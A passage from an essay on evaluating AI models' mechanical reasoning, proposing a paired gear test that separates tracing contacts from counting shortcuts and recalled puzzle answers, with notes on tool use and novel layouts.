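Ferrara disabled the models' tools. In ordinary use, many models can write and run programs, which avoids most slips in long calculations. For gears, a short program can apply the contact rule to a list of contacts.

What we can learn about a model from such a solution depends on what the model contributed. If it wrote the program itself for an unfamiliar layout, it supplied both the mechanism and the bindings, in Posner and colleagues' terms. But a model can also load a physics library, such as Pymunk, which Ferrara used to build the problems in DominoBench. The library's programmers then supply the laws of motion, and the model supplies the list of objects and their positions. That still takes some understanding of the scene, but a correct answer is weak evidence that the model could have predicted the motion itself.

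Alternatively, the program might only count the gears and check whether the number is odd. For an open chain, it would print the same answer as the other two. Programs are easier to check than a network's internal activity because anyone can read them and run them on other cases. A tester can take the program that a model wrote for a row of five gears and try it on a ring of five. If it reports that the last gear turns clockwise, the program contains only the parity rule. The model might still be able to handle the ring and have written a short program because the question required nothing more, so the next step would be to ask it for a program that handles any layout.

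A simulation also depends on accurate input. In the seesaw problem, a program that overestimates the counterweight's width by a quarter of a square will give the wrong answer even though its calculations are correct. Tools therefore remove most calculation errors, but not errors in perception or in the choice of rule.

### A test with gears

We can now put together a gear test that distinguishes several strategies. In each item below, a motor turns gear A clockwise, and the question is which way a named gear turns, if it turns at all. We compare four strategies:

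- **Contact:** pass the direction across every contact and check for contradictions.
- **Count all:** count all the gears, and answer "the same way as A" if the number is odd.
- **Count the route:** do the same, but count only the gears on the shortest route from A to the gear in question.
- **Recall:** use the answers to two familiar puzzles, that gears in a row alternate and that gears in a closed loop lock.

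The items come in pairs, as in DominoBench. "Locked" means that nothing can turn.

| Item | Contact | Count all | Count the route | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Row A–B–C–D–E. Which way does E turn? | clockwise | clockwise | clockwise | clockwise |
| 1b. The same row, with a gear F touching only C. E? | clockwise | anticlockwise | clockwise | clockwise |
| 2a. Triangle, with A, B and C all touching. C? | locked | clockwise | anticlockwise | locked |
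| 2b. The same triangle, with a gap between C and A. C? | clockwise | clockwise | clockwise | locked |
| 3a. Square A–B–C–D, with D touching A. C? | clockwise | anticlockwise | clockwise | locked |
| 3b. The square squeezed into a diamond, so that A also touches C. C? | locked | anticlockwise | anticlockwise | locked |
| 4a. Row A–B–C–D. D? | anticlockwise | anticlockwise | anticlockwise | anticlockwise |
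| 4b. A meshes with B, C is fixed to B on the same axle, and C meshes with D. D? | clockwise | anticlockwise | anticlockwise | anticlockwise |

The contact column gives the correct answers. Counting all the gears gets three of the eight items right, while counting along the route and recall each get five. If the tester gives credit only when both items in a pair are right, contact scores four out of four, counting along the route and recall each score one, and counting all the gears scores zero. Items 2 and 3 distinguish counting along the route from recall, because only one of the two strategies gets each item right.

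Item 2a on its own would be a poor test. The locked triangle is a well-known puzzle, so a correct answer may come from memory. Opening a small gap makes the familiar answer wrong while leaving the picture almost unchanged. Asking a model the familiar versions first would show what it recalls, since a model that had learned about gears from logos might recall that three gears in a triangle turn together.

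Asking about speeds can make pair 4 harder. Suppose A and C have 10 teeth, B and D have 20, and the motor turns A at 60 rpm. In the simple row, D turns at 30 rpm. In 4b, B and C both turn at 30 rpm because they share an axle, and C drives D at half that speed, 15 rpm. Someone who remembers that only the first and last gears matter in a row would answer 30 rpm in both cases.

A further series tests whether a model can replace one mechanism and keep the rest. It starts with the triangle in 2a, with three wheels of equal size, and replaces the contacts one at a time with belts, which make both wheels turn the same way. With one belt between B and C, the triangle turns, because A drives both B and C anticlockwise, as the belt requires. With a second belt between A and B, it locks again, and with three belts all the wheels turn clockwise. A loop can turn only if it contains an even number of meshing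 contacts, and none of the three shortcuts in the table represents that number.

The tester can separate seeing from reasoning by presenting each item both as a picture and as a written list of contacts. A model that succeeds with the list but fails with the picture probably misread the picture. The tester could confirm this by asking the model to list the contacts it sees before it answers. The pictures should include gaps of several widths, because of what Pastukhov and colleagues found in people. A model that reasons from contact should change its answer as soon as the teeth no longer meet, whereas one that responds to how close the gears look might change it gradually.

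The layouts also have to be new, or the test will soon measure whether models remember it. A program can generate unlimited layouts and compute the answers. *SpaceAct* (2026) similarly uses an exhaustive search to solve its mechanical puzzles, which include a lock made of seven to twelve interlocking sliding bars. Long rows of gears belong in a separate part of the test, since a model that applies the contact rule one gear at a time may make mistakes that a model that counts the gears does not. Runs in which the model may write programs also belong in a separate part, and the tester should try each saved program on all the other layouts.

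People should also take the test, with each item timed. If Schwartz and Black are right, those who have started counting will slow down when they reach an item such as 4b, and some will trace the gears with their hands again. The comparable sign in a model's written reasoning would be a switch from counting back to working through the contacts, after identifying that two of the gears share an axle.
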